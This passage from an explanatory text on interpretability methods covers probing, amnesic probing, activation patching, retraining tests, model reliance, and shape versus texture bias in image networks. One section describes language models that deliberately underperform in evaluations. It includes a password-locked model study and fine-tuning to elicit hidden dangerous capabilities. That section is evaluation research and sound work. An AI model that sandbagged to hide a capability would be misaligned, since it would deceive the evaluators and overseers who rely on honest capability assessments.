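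These controls test whether the probe reads something from the model, but not whether the model needs it. Ravichander and colleagues, whose models encoded tense without needing it, also built an artificial task in which models judged whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller models encoded it less but did the task equally well. Irrelevant information may therefore persist because a large model has room for it. Peng and Nuchged have since reported a similar gap between encoding and use for tone of voice.

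Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more meaningful than its success. But a more powerful probe might succeed, and a method that builds new inputs offers stronger evidence that a cue is gone. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) keep the network's weights fixed and adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same activity at a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound. If two inputs with different values of a cue produce identical activity at that layer, no probe there can tell them apart, and later layers cannot recover the difference in a network that passes information only forwards. In practice the match is only approximate, so a small trace of the cue could survive. Many inputs matched at late layers were unrecognisable to people, although the networks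 still classified them as the original objects or words.

### Removing a property from internal activity

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) adapted probes to test whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe to read the property from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, and removed the directions the probe relied on from the layer's activity. They repeated this with new probes until a linear probe could do little better than guess the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left.

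Removing anything may do damage, so for comparison they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the property back as an explicit label and retrained the last step, to test whether losing the property caused the damage.

Properties that probes detected with similar accuracy differed greatly in their effect on word prediction. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction unchanged. Removing detailed parts of speech, which probes detected with 90 percent accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss of word prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that phrase boundaries may still matter in earlier layers.

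The size of the effects has not held up as well. To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional layer, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment. With the original procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties, so the procedure could not show that BERT used those two. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction for each category.

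| Property removed | Original procedure in the repeat (word accuracy, percent) | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

Intact BERT scored 94.1 percent. The more precise method supports the original claim that BERT uses these properties, but also shows that most of the original drop in score came from losing other information. LEACE, another precise method, produced even smaller drops, so the experiments provide stronger evidence that BERT uses these properties than of how much it relies on them.

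Switching a property to another value may work better than erasing it. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", a researcher can alter BERT's activity so that it encodes a plural subject and see whether the prediction changes from "locks" to "lock". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separate probes to check how fully each method changed the target property and how much it disturbed another. Methods that changed the target more fully tended to disturb the other property more, and none was reliable in every layer, but switching was more reliable than erasing throughout. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied similar checks to a model with 8 billion weights. Its new method changed the target property completely, though in one set of sentences an older method disturbed other properties less.

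Canby and colleagues also point out that some critics of erasing had tested whether a model could learn to use the property again after further training, which is a question of learnability rather than use.

### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether part of a network's activity affects its answer, and it does not require a probe. The researcher runs the network on one input, stores part of its activity, and copies that part into a run on another input. If activity from a picture of a cat changes the network's answer for a picture of an elephant to "cat", the copied part affects the answer. A refinement called distributed alignment search first learns which combinations of units to copy, because a cue may be spread over many units.

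Patching copies activity from one run of a network into another, which may create a state that no real input produces. Suppose that the natural activity of two units always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first unit from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any shape of the natural range, enough patching of individual units will produce states outside it. They also found such states with three common methods.

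Some departures from the activity that natural inputs produce are harmless because they do not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that natural inputs do not, and the answer may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. This matters particularly for unused cues. If patching makes a network answer by outline, its weights contain a route from the patched activity to the answer, but there may be no natural input that activates that route. Testing the network on silhouettes would help to settle whether there is.

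### From one trained model to its architecture

All these methods examine the weights that one training run produced. If a method shows that the trained model uses a cue, it also shows that the architecture can learn to use that cue. But when the model doesn't use a cue, examining that model alone can't show whether its architecture could have learned to.

The toy network with weight 0 on the outline and 2 on the skin computes the same function as a network whose architecture has no connection from the outline to the output. Only the first could learn to use the outline, but tests on the input and gradients with respect to the input give the same results for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) even requires attributions to be the same for any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs. LRP breaks this requirement, but only because it depends on how the present weights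 do the calculation, not on what other weights could do.

Explanation methods help show that a network can use a cue only when they find evidence of the cue inside it. If a linear probe reads a cue from the last hidden layer, a researcher could copy the probe's weights into the output layer, provided that layer has the same form. The resulting network would have the same architecture and would use the cue, so a successful probe can prove that the architecture can express this use. Training the probe also shows that the step from the last hidden layer to the cue can be learned from labelled examples. If a model already uses a cue, its own training procedure can teach that use.

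When an explanation method fails to find a cue in a trained network, the architecture may still be able to learn it. Hermann and Lampinen's probes could not reliably read the hard cue from some networks, although the architecture could learn it. In the watermark experiment, a researcher who saw only the networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal might have wrongly concluded that the design could not use the watermark, but the networks trained on the biased pictures did use it. To find out whether an architecture can learn an unused cue, researchers have to change the training, for example by removing the other cue that made it redundant.

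| Method | Question it answers about the trained model | Claim it can support | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How would a small change in each input change the output? | Local influence on the output | Suppressors get large scores |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How does this output divide among the inputs? | A hypothesis about use | Noise and visually prominent features get high scores |
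| Shapley values, interventional | How much does each input change the output, averaged over all orders? | Influence on the output | The method creates impossible combinations of inputs |
| Shapley values, observational | How much does each input help to predict the output? | Association with the output | Unused cues get credit |
| Removing or altering a cue in the input | Does the answer change with the cue? | Used | The change may affect other properties or make the input strange |
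| Cue conflict | Which cue does the answer follow? | The winning cue is used | The losing cue may work when it is alone |
| Probe | Can a stated kind of reader recover the cue? | Encoded | The probe may do the work, and the model may ignore the cue |
| Erasing or switching a property in internal activity | Does the answer depend on this encoded property? | Used | The change may damage other information |
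| Activation patching | Does this part of the activity affect the answer? | Used | Unnatural activity may open dormant pathways |

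## How to test what an architecture could learn

When researchers retrain a network to use a neglected cue, they can start from random weights, continue from the trained model's weights, or change only the last layer. The more of the trained model they keep, the more they learn about that model as well as its architecture.

### Training with only one cue left

The most direct test is to train a new network from random weights on data in which only the cue in question indicates the answer. The researcher removes the competing cue, holds it constant or scrambles it. If the network then does well on examples it was not trained on, the architecture can learn the cue. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, their networks learned the slab cues. Other researchers have retrained image networks on pictures in which only shape identifies the object, and auditory networks on altered sound.

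The test fails if the new data contain a shortcut of their own. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, to tell closed outlines from outlines with a gap, which it did with 99.95 percent accuracy. A second network that could only add up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide still reached almost 90 percent, even though the task seems to require following the line all the way round. It could use loose ends on short pieces of line, which in these pictures were a sign of an open outline.

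ResNet-50 apparently did not rely heavily on those loose ends, but it had not learned what a closed outline is either. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines. To show that a retrained network uses a cue, researchers therefore need test pictures that differ from the training pictures in everything except the cue.

### The best possible use of the input

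A retrained network may also fail because the input does not contain enough information. An ideal observer is an imaginary system that makes the best possible use of its input. It knows how probable each answer y is for every input x, and always gives the most probable one:

answer(x) = the y with the highest P(y | x)

No network, whatever its architecture, can be right more often on average than an ideal observer that receives the same input.

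Suppose that cue A is right 90 percent of the time and cue B 85 percent, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally common. The ideal observer always gives A's answer, because A is more likely to be right when the cues conflict. Its accuracy is therefore 90 percent with or without B. Cue B changes only its confidence, which rises to 98 percent when the cues agree and falls to 61 percent when they conflict. Adding B reduces its average loss from 0.47 bits to 0.32. A network that never follows B against A may therefore be making the best possible choice every time.

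For real photographs, nobody knows the probabilities that an ideal observer would need. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, instead train and test a network on pictures that contain only the cue of interest. They treat its accuracy as the most that other networks of that design are likely to achieve, although an ideal observer might do better.

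### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes its scores from the activity h(x) of the layer below:

scores = W · h(x) + b

Kirichenko and colleagues keep everything that produces h(x) fixed, discard W and b, and train new ones on a small set of examples in which the misleading cue no longer indicates the answer. This amounts to training a linear probe and then using it as the output layer.

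One of their tests used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, the background matched the bird 95 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy for this task and three others, before and after the researchers retrained the last layer. The "worst group" is the combination of right answer and misleading cue, such as water birds on land, with the lowest accuracy.

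| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

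The networks already encoded the information needed for the difficult groups but gave it too little weight. Average accuracy fell because the misleading cue helped on most examples.

Even a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background encoded the birds well. It scored 38.4 percent on the worst group, but 94 percent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. However, the bird networks had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so they may have learned to encode birds from those photographs.

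Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on pictures like those Shah and colleagues used, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit always gave the right answer in training, the networks had 0 percent accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower image well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or truck, this worked only when the digit had been wrong in some of the training pictures, but 1 percent of them was enough. In many of these cases the networks encoded the harder cue, even though Shah and colleagues had found that networks' answers did not depend on it at all.

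If a new last layer can't use the cue, the cue may still be present in an earlier layer, or in a form that a linear layer can't read. Researchers can then fine-tune the network by continuing to train all its layers for a few steps or on a few examples. Fine-tuning can bring out more than a new last layer can, but it can also teach the network more, so its success is weaker evidence about the original weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that favoured texture, the network came to rely more on shape, but still much less than one trained from the start on pictures without useful texture.

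### Removing a cue and retraining

Researchers can also remove a cue and measure how much accuracy newly trained networks lose. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed this procedure in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to evaluate attribution methods, which rank a picture's pixels by estimated importance. The researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with an average colour, then train five new networks from random weights on the altered pictures. If the method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

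A drop in accuracy on altered pictures is hard to interpret without retraining. ResNet-50 networks trained on intact ImageNet pictures were right 76.68 percent of the time. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels cut their accuracy to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the first networks had not been trained on altered pictures, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the useful information.

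The new networks do not show what the original one relied on. Suppose the toy network has weight 0 on the outline and 2 on the skin. If we remove the skin from every picture, this network can only guess. But a new network trained without the skin learns the outline and gets every picture right. Its accuracy would suggest that the skin was unimportant, although the original network relied on nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are not testing the original model, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes another attribution method, similarly describes remove-and-retrain as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

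This limitation is an advantage when the question is about the architecture. If a network stays accurate without the cue it normally relies on, the architecture can learn from the remaining cues. The researcher needs to check that removing the cue doesn't reveal the answer, because a network could identify a cat from the outline left after the cat is cut out of an image.

### Model reliance and model class reliance

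Retraining can produce models that are equally accurate but rely on different cues. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define two quantities that separate a statement about one model from a statement about all good models. The first is model reliance, which compares a fixed model's average loss with and without the help of a cue:

MR(f) = (loss of f with the cue scrambled) / (loss of f with the cue intact)

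We scramble a cue by replacing its value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random. The cue keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the answer. Model reliance is the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before, so a value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference to the loss and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. The value can fall below 1 if the model has learned the relationship between the cue and the answer backwards.

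Suppose we have 180 pictures of cats and 180 of elephants, taken in poor light. The outline points to the wrong animal in 60 of the pictures, and so does the skin. These errors are independent and equally common for both animals, so both cues are wrong in 10 pictures and they conflict in 100. If the loss is the number of wrong answers, four rules do equally well:

| Rule | Errors, outline intact | Expected errors, outline scrambled | Reliance on outline |
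|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the skin | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Say "cat" if either cue indicates a cat | 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Say "elephant" if either cue indicates an elephant | 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Follow the outline | 60 | 180 | 3.0 |

The first model scores 1.0 because it never uses the outline. The last model has no other cue, so it is wrong half the time when the outline is scrambled, which gives it a score of 180/60 = 3.0. Accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't distinguish the two models.

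Model class reliance is the range of model reliance over all nearly equally good models of a stated class. A model counts as good if its loss is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model:

MCR(ε) = [lowest MR(f), highest MR(f)] over all good models f

No other rule based only on these two cues makes as few as 60 errors, so with ε = 0 the range is 1.0 to 3.0. The lower end of 1.0 means that a model can ignore the outline without making more errors, and the upper end of 3.0 means that the class also contains a good model that depends on it. Every good model would have to rely on the outline if the lower end were well above 1, and none would rely on it much if the upper end were close to 1.

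Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect its formula, so they examined many models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relied on these factors as much as COMPAS did.

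Model reliance differs from a common procedure that fits one model with a variable and another without it, then compares their losses. Because this procedure compares two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. The same is true of remove-and-retrain.

Computing the full range, which describes what good models in the class can express, remained an open problem for neural networks when Fisher and colleagues wrote. Researchers can train many networks and calculate model reliance for each, but this shows only what a particular training procedure learns and may miss good networks that training rarely or never reaches. The ratio is also undefined for a model that makes no errors, because the loss in the denominator is zero. Fisher and colleagues note that researchers can use the difference between the two losses instead.

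### Why success proves more than failure

One successful training run shows that the architecture did not prevent an earlier model from using a cue, provided that the new network actually uses it. A failed run has many possible explanations. There may be too little training data, the data may contain a shortcut, the procedure for updating the weights may be unsuitable, or the network may be too small. The starting weights can also matter, as they did when Abbe and colleagues' networks learned parity.

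Translation invariance, the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, shows why the cause of a failure needs testing. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, but a filter's response moves with the object, and later layers can weight positions differently. The design therefore does not guarantee invariance, although many researchers assumed it did. Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested a range of these networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*. Without suitable training, only one design was invariant, and the others failed to recognise new objects in places where they had not seen them during training.

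All the networks could learn to recognise new objects in new places after earlier training on ImageNet. Training on much simpler pictures was sometimes enough, as long as the objects appeared all over the canvas. Because the networks could do this with new objects, they had learned something more general than where the earlier objects might be. Further training could destroy this ability. A network of this kind that fails to recognise objects in new places may therefore have an architecture that can learn invariance to position, and may even have been invariant earlier in its training.

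### Whether retraining reveals or creates a capacity

Success after fine-tuning does not show that a model already had the capacity, just as learning Mandarin does not show that a person could already speak it. Researchers need further evidence before they attribute the success to the model's original weights.

Researchers can get some of that evidence from an untrained baseline, a copy of the network with random weights that receives the same fine-tuning. If the copy does just as well, the fine-tuning data were enough to teach the task. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues made this comparison in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), using 6,400 pictures, each showing two irregular closed shapes that were either the same or different. Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on new shapes. Those pretrained with CLIP,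 a procedure that teaches networks to match pictures with captions, reached nearly 100 percent, so the earlier training had clearly contributed something.

Linear probes of one CLIP model could tell same from different with 80 to 100 percent accuracy before any fine-tuning, depending on the type of picture. The model therefore already encoded sameness in an easily readable form, so pretraining may have contributed more than a useful component such as the ability to separate an object from its background. Since probes can also read cues from untrained networks, the most convincing comparison would include a probe of an untrained copy.

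The amount of fine-tuning data matters because a few examples carry little information. Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. If a network learns from ten examples to answer a wide variety of new inputs correctly, most of what it needs must come from its existing weights or its architecture. Training an untrained copy on the same examples helps to tell which. With a million examples, much more could have come from the fine-tuning data.

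Speed of learning offers similar evidence. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, measured it by the area under the curve of accuracy during training, which is larger when accuracy rises early. If a model only has to give more weight to a cue it already encodes, it should improve sooner than an untrained copy. The comparison is fair only if both use suitable step sizes and update the same parts of the network. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on arbitrary labels, like those in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If it learns them just as quickly, its speed on the real task is not evidence of an existing capacity.

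### The dispute over same and different

Researchers have used many of these tests to study whether image networks can learn to judge if two shapes are the same. Most of the studies use pictures from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems published in 2011. In the first problem, each picture shows two closed black curves, and the right answer is "same" if they are identical except for position.

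A network can easily express equality when it receives the two items as separate lists of numbers. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) gives a solution with one hidden layer, but notes that this does not show whether training on limited data would find it. A simple version uses two hidden units for each pair of corresponding numbers a and b. One outputs a − b if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for b − a. Their sum is |a − b|, and the total over all pairs is zero only if the lists are identical. This works for items that never appeared in training because the total depends only on the differences between the two lists.

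In a picture, the two shapes can appear anywhere, so the network must first find the numbers to compare. Ricci and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 problems. The networks learned many of the spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two, but did worse on problems about sameness. People needed about six examples to learn the hardest sameness problem, while the best network did not perform significantly above chance after a million examples.

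The problems also differed in how their pictures looked, so the researchers built a second test that used the same pictures for both kinds of question. In one task, a network had to judge whether two patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically. In the other, it had to judge whether they were identical. It learned the first task immediately in every run. On the second, more than half of the runs never got beyond chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even after 20 million training pictures.

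Larger patterns did not make the task harder, so Ricci and colleagues proposed that a network can detect sameness by subtracting one region of the picture from another, but needs a different template for each arrangement of the two shapes. Larger pictures allow more arrangements. They concluded that visual relations "can quickly exceed the representational capacity of feedforward networks", which pass information only forwards. They suggested that solving this might require feedback mechanisms such as attention.

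This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Failed training runs show that a task is hard to learn, but some setting of the weights might still solve it. Some runs succeeded in conditions where others of the same design failed, so the design alone could not explain those failures. Firestone nevertheless thought that a fair test had shown a difference between people and networks. The networks had the same two answers to choose from as people, and the pictures did not obviously favour human vision. He compared the networks to Nim, the chimpanzee who failed to learn sign language, and limited his conclusion to these architectures.

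Funke and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet images. It reached high accuracy on all the problems, including those about sameness, with only 28,000 training pictures for each. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so these tasks do not require feedback. With 1,000 pictures, it did worse on sameness than on spatial relations. Funke and colleagues argue that even this gap does not reveal a difference from human vision, because people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience.

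ResNet-50 was both deeper than the earlier networks and pretrained, so either difference could explain its success. Tartaglini and colleagues later found that ResNet-50 stayed at chance when they trained it from random weights on 6,400 pictures, so depth alone was not enough with that much data.

The input format also affects what a model can learn. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a method that solved many of the sameness problems from only 20 training pictures. It used the strengths of each picture's spatial frequencies instead of pixels. Repeated shapes produce clear peaks in these frequencies, so the conversion makes information already in the picture easier to use.

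#### Whether the networks learned the relation

ResNet-50 succeeded on test pictures drawn in the same style as the training pictures. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on the original curves and tested them on nine new kinds of picture. They measured how often a network gave a random "same" picture a higher score than a random "different" one. The networks scored above 90 percent on new pictures in the original style, and also did well on irregular and regular polygons, which look similar to the curves. But ResNet-50 scored no more than 70 percent on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and pairs of bent lines.

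Training on nine kinds of picture and testing on the tenth improved the results, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines. A network designed to compare parts of a picture also did poorly on them. Puebla and Bowers concluded that same–different relations were beyond current convolutional networks. In Nautilus, Puebla said "it's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" without some addition. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept but advised caution about claiming that convolutional networks in general could not learn it.

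Tartaglini and colleagues then changed the pretraining and the architecture. They fine-tuned an image transformer pretrained with CLIP on irregular closed curves, then tested it on three unfamiliar kinds of picture. It was correct on 97.7 percent of tests with handwritten characters, 99.1 percent with coloured and textured shapes, and 96.7 percent with photographs of objects. A convolutional ResNet-50, also pretrained with CLIP, averaged 83.9 percent across the same three kinds.

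The choice of fine-tuning pictures made a large difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the same transformer on photographs of objects, it scored 100 percent on new photographs but only 50 percent, which is chance, on the curves. Photographs can be compared by colour or texture, so the network did not have to learn to compare shapes. Someone who had tried only photographs might have blamed the architecture for the failure on the curves. Luck also mattered, because one of the five fine-tuning runs on curves generalised much worse than the others.

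#### The small networks tested again

Even after these results, the original verdict could still be true of the small networks of 2018. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tested those designs again, with two, four and six convolutional layers, on the original curves and Puebla and Bowers's nine other kinds of picture. With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most kinds.

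Gupta and colleagues then changed only the training algorithm. In ordinary training, the weights φ change so as to reduce the sum of the losses L_t(φ) over all tasks t, where each task here is one kind of picture. In meta-learning, the aim is to find starting weights θ from which a small step of learning gives good results:

minimise Σ L_t(θ − α · ∂L_t/∂θ)

α is the size of that step. In practice, the network adjusts to four to ten labelled pictures, and its score on three others determines how θ changes. Features that help only with the pictures it adjusted to do not improve the score, so this procedure favours features that also help with new pictures.

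With meta-learning and the same training pictures, the six-layer network reached almost perfect accuracy on all ten kinds of picture. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95 percent or higher for seven of the ten. It was lower for arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, but still above chance on bent lines, where Puebla and Bowers's much larger networks had failed. The two results are not fully comparable, because a meta-learned network trains on a few labelled pictures before it is tested. Still, the accuracy on familiar kinds shows that the six-layer network could learn the task and that its earlier failure was due to ordinary training. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most kinds even with meta-learning, perhaps because of its size.

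The evidence also extends beyond simple pairs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses networks that learned, through standard training, to judge whether two pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. The networks generalised when each item was a pattern spread over many numbers, but they did not have to find the items in a picture.

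An architecture that can learn a relation may still need far more data than one with the comparison built in. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network with units that compare the same feature of two objects, so their output reflects how the objects differ rather than what they are. Its accuracy fell only slightly when it was trained on extremely few objects, whereas transformers needed rich training data to learn the rules. However, the network has limited ability to combine several relations at once. By 2026, the blanket claim that standard networks cannot learn same and different was no longer tenable, but how much training they needed and how far they generalised still depended heavily on their design.

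### Fine-tuning before declaring a capability absent

Evaluators of language models face the same problem when they decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems. A model that fails when prompted may lack the capability, but it may also refuse, misinterpret the format or have learned to give weaker answers than it could. Before concluding that the model lacks the capability, evaluators can fine-tune it on worked examples of the task, or reward it for successful attempts, and then test it on new problems.

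Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, so the researchers knew the abilities were there. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore these abilities fully. It sometimes also restored abilities that the demonstrations did not cover and could hardly have taught from scratch. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which may be unavailable for tasks that exceed human ability.

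OpenAI used fine-tuning in this way to assess gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and computer security. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's existing models.

When assessing the risk of misuse, the main question is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to get a capability from a model by fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning reveals the capability or creates it matters less, because a malicious user could benefit either way. An evaluator who reports that a model lacks a capability should therefore state how much of these resources went into trying to elicit it, since a more determined user might succeed.

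## Shape and distance cues in image networks

Trained image networks often neglect shape when they recognise objects and apparent size when they judge distance, although people rely on both cues. Researchers have retrained networks extensively to study shape but much less to study size, so we can conclude more about shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture but replaces its surface patterns with those of another. The pictures came from 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network that failed to recognise the cat with elephant skin had recognised the cat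 in the original picture.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned from ImageNet photographs. The researchers counted how often each answer matched the shape or the texture and calculated

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

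| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias (percent) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

This score leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 named the texture in 48.4 percent of the pictures, the shape in 11.7 percent and something else in 40 percent. If the network were blind to shape, the 51.6 percent of answers that did not match the texture would be spread evenly over the 15 other categories, and it would name the shape by chance about 3.4 percent of the time. So unless style transfer left traces of the original texture, this texture-biased network did use shape, but only weakly.

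Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures with little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on pictures reduced to edges. But silhouettes look unlike any photograph in the training set, so these errors may come from the unfamiliar style rather than an inability to use the outline.

### Training pictures without useful texture

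To find out whether the training pictures were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new set, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicated the object, but most of the shape remained. They used a different style transfer method for the test pictures, so a network could not do well just by getting used to one method.

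They trained a network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, to check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the stylised pictures. The right label was among its five best guesses 70 percent of the time on ordinary photographs but 10 percent of the time on the stylised pictures, where a normal ResNet-50 reached 79 percent.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for the same architecture trained on photographs. Although it had not trained on any ordinary photographs, its five best guesses included the right label for 82.6 percent of them. A ResNet-50 trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on photographs classified photographs slightly more accurately than one trained only on photographs (76.7 against 76.1 percent). This architecture can therefore represent a solution that uses shape, and can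 learn one through ordinary training on suitable pictures.

Later work suggests that the jump from 22 to 81 percent overstates how much the network learned about shape. In the test pictures, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and tested ordinary networks again. Their shape bias rose about as much as it does after training on stylised pictures. Retraining may therefore have raised shape bias partly by teaching the network to ignore the background.

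The two cues are also not fully separated. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often made the texture from many copies of the object, such as many small bottles for a "bottle texture". *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the contours of these copies are still visible in the stylised picture. A network that classifies such a picture as a bottle may therefore be responding to the shape of the small bottles.

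### Blur, noise and larger crops

Networks can also learn to rely more on shape without any paintings. Hermann and colleagues noted that standard training uses random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8 percent of its area. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but no recognisable outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue in training than in the original photographs. When the researchers used centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, and it also rose in the other three architectures they tested.

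They then altered the training photographs in ways that resemble natural changes in viewing conditions. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (percent) | Correct on photographs (percent) | Correct on sketches (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
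| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64 percent of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations to 75 instead of 50 percent of examples | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The last two networks favoured shape, but the final one was 5.5 points less accurate on photographs than the first. Texture is a useful cue in ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds with similar shapes.

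Changing the architecture had much less effect. A version of ResNet-50 that used attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the convolutional version. CORNet-S, which is modeled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3 percent.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder to learn than texture. They trained networks on pictures with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small letters, because both cues were letters from the same alphabet. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter than the small ones.

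### Shape inside a texture-biased network

Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ordinary photographs and trained linear probes to identify the shape or the texture in the style-transfer pictures, because retraining the networks could not show what they had originally encoded. Guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified shape in 77.9 percent of pictures and texture in 65.6 percent. In a late layer of ResNet-50, they identified texture in 80.9 percent and shape in 66.2 percent. In both networks, the probes identified shape less accurately in the layers closest to the output.

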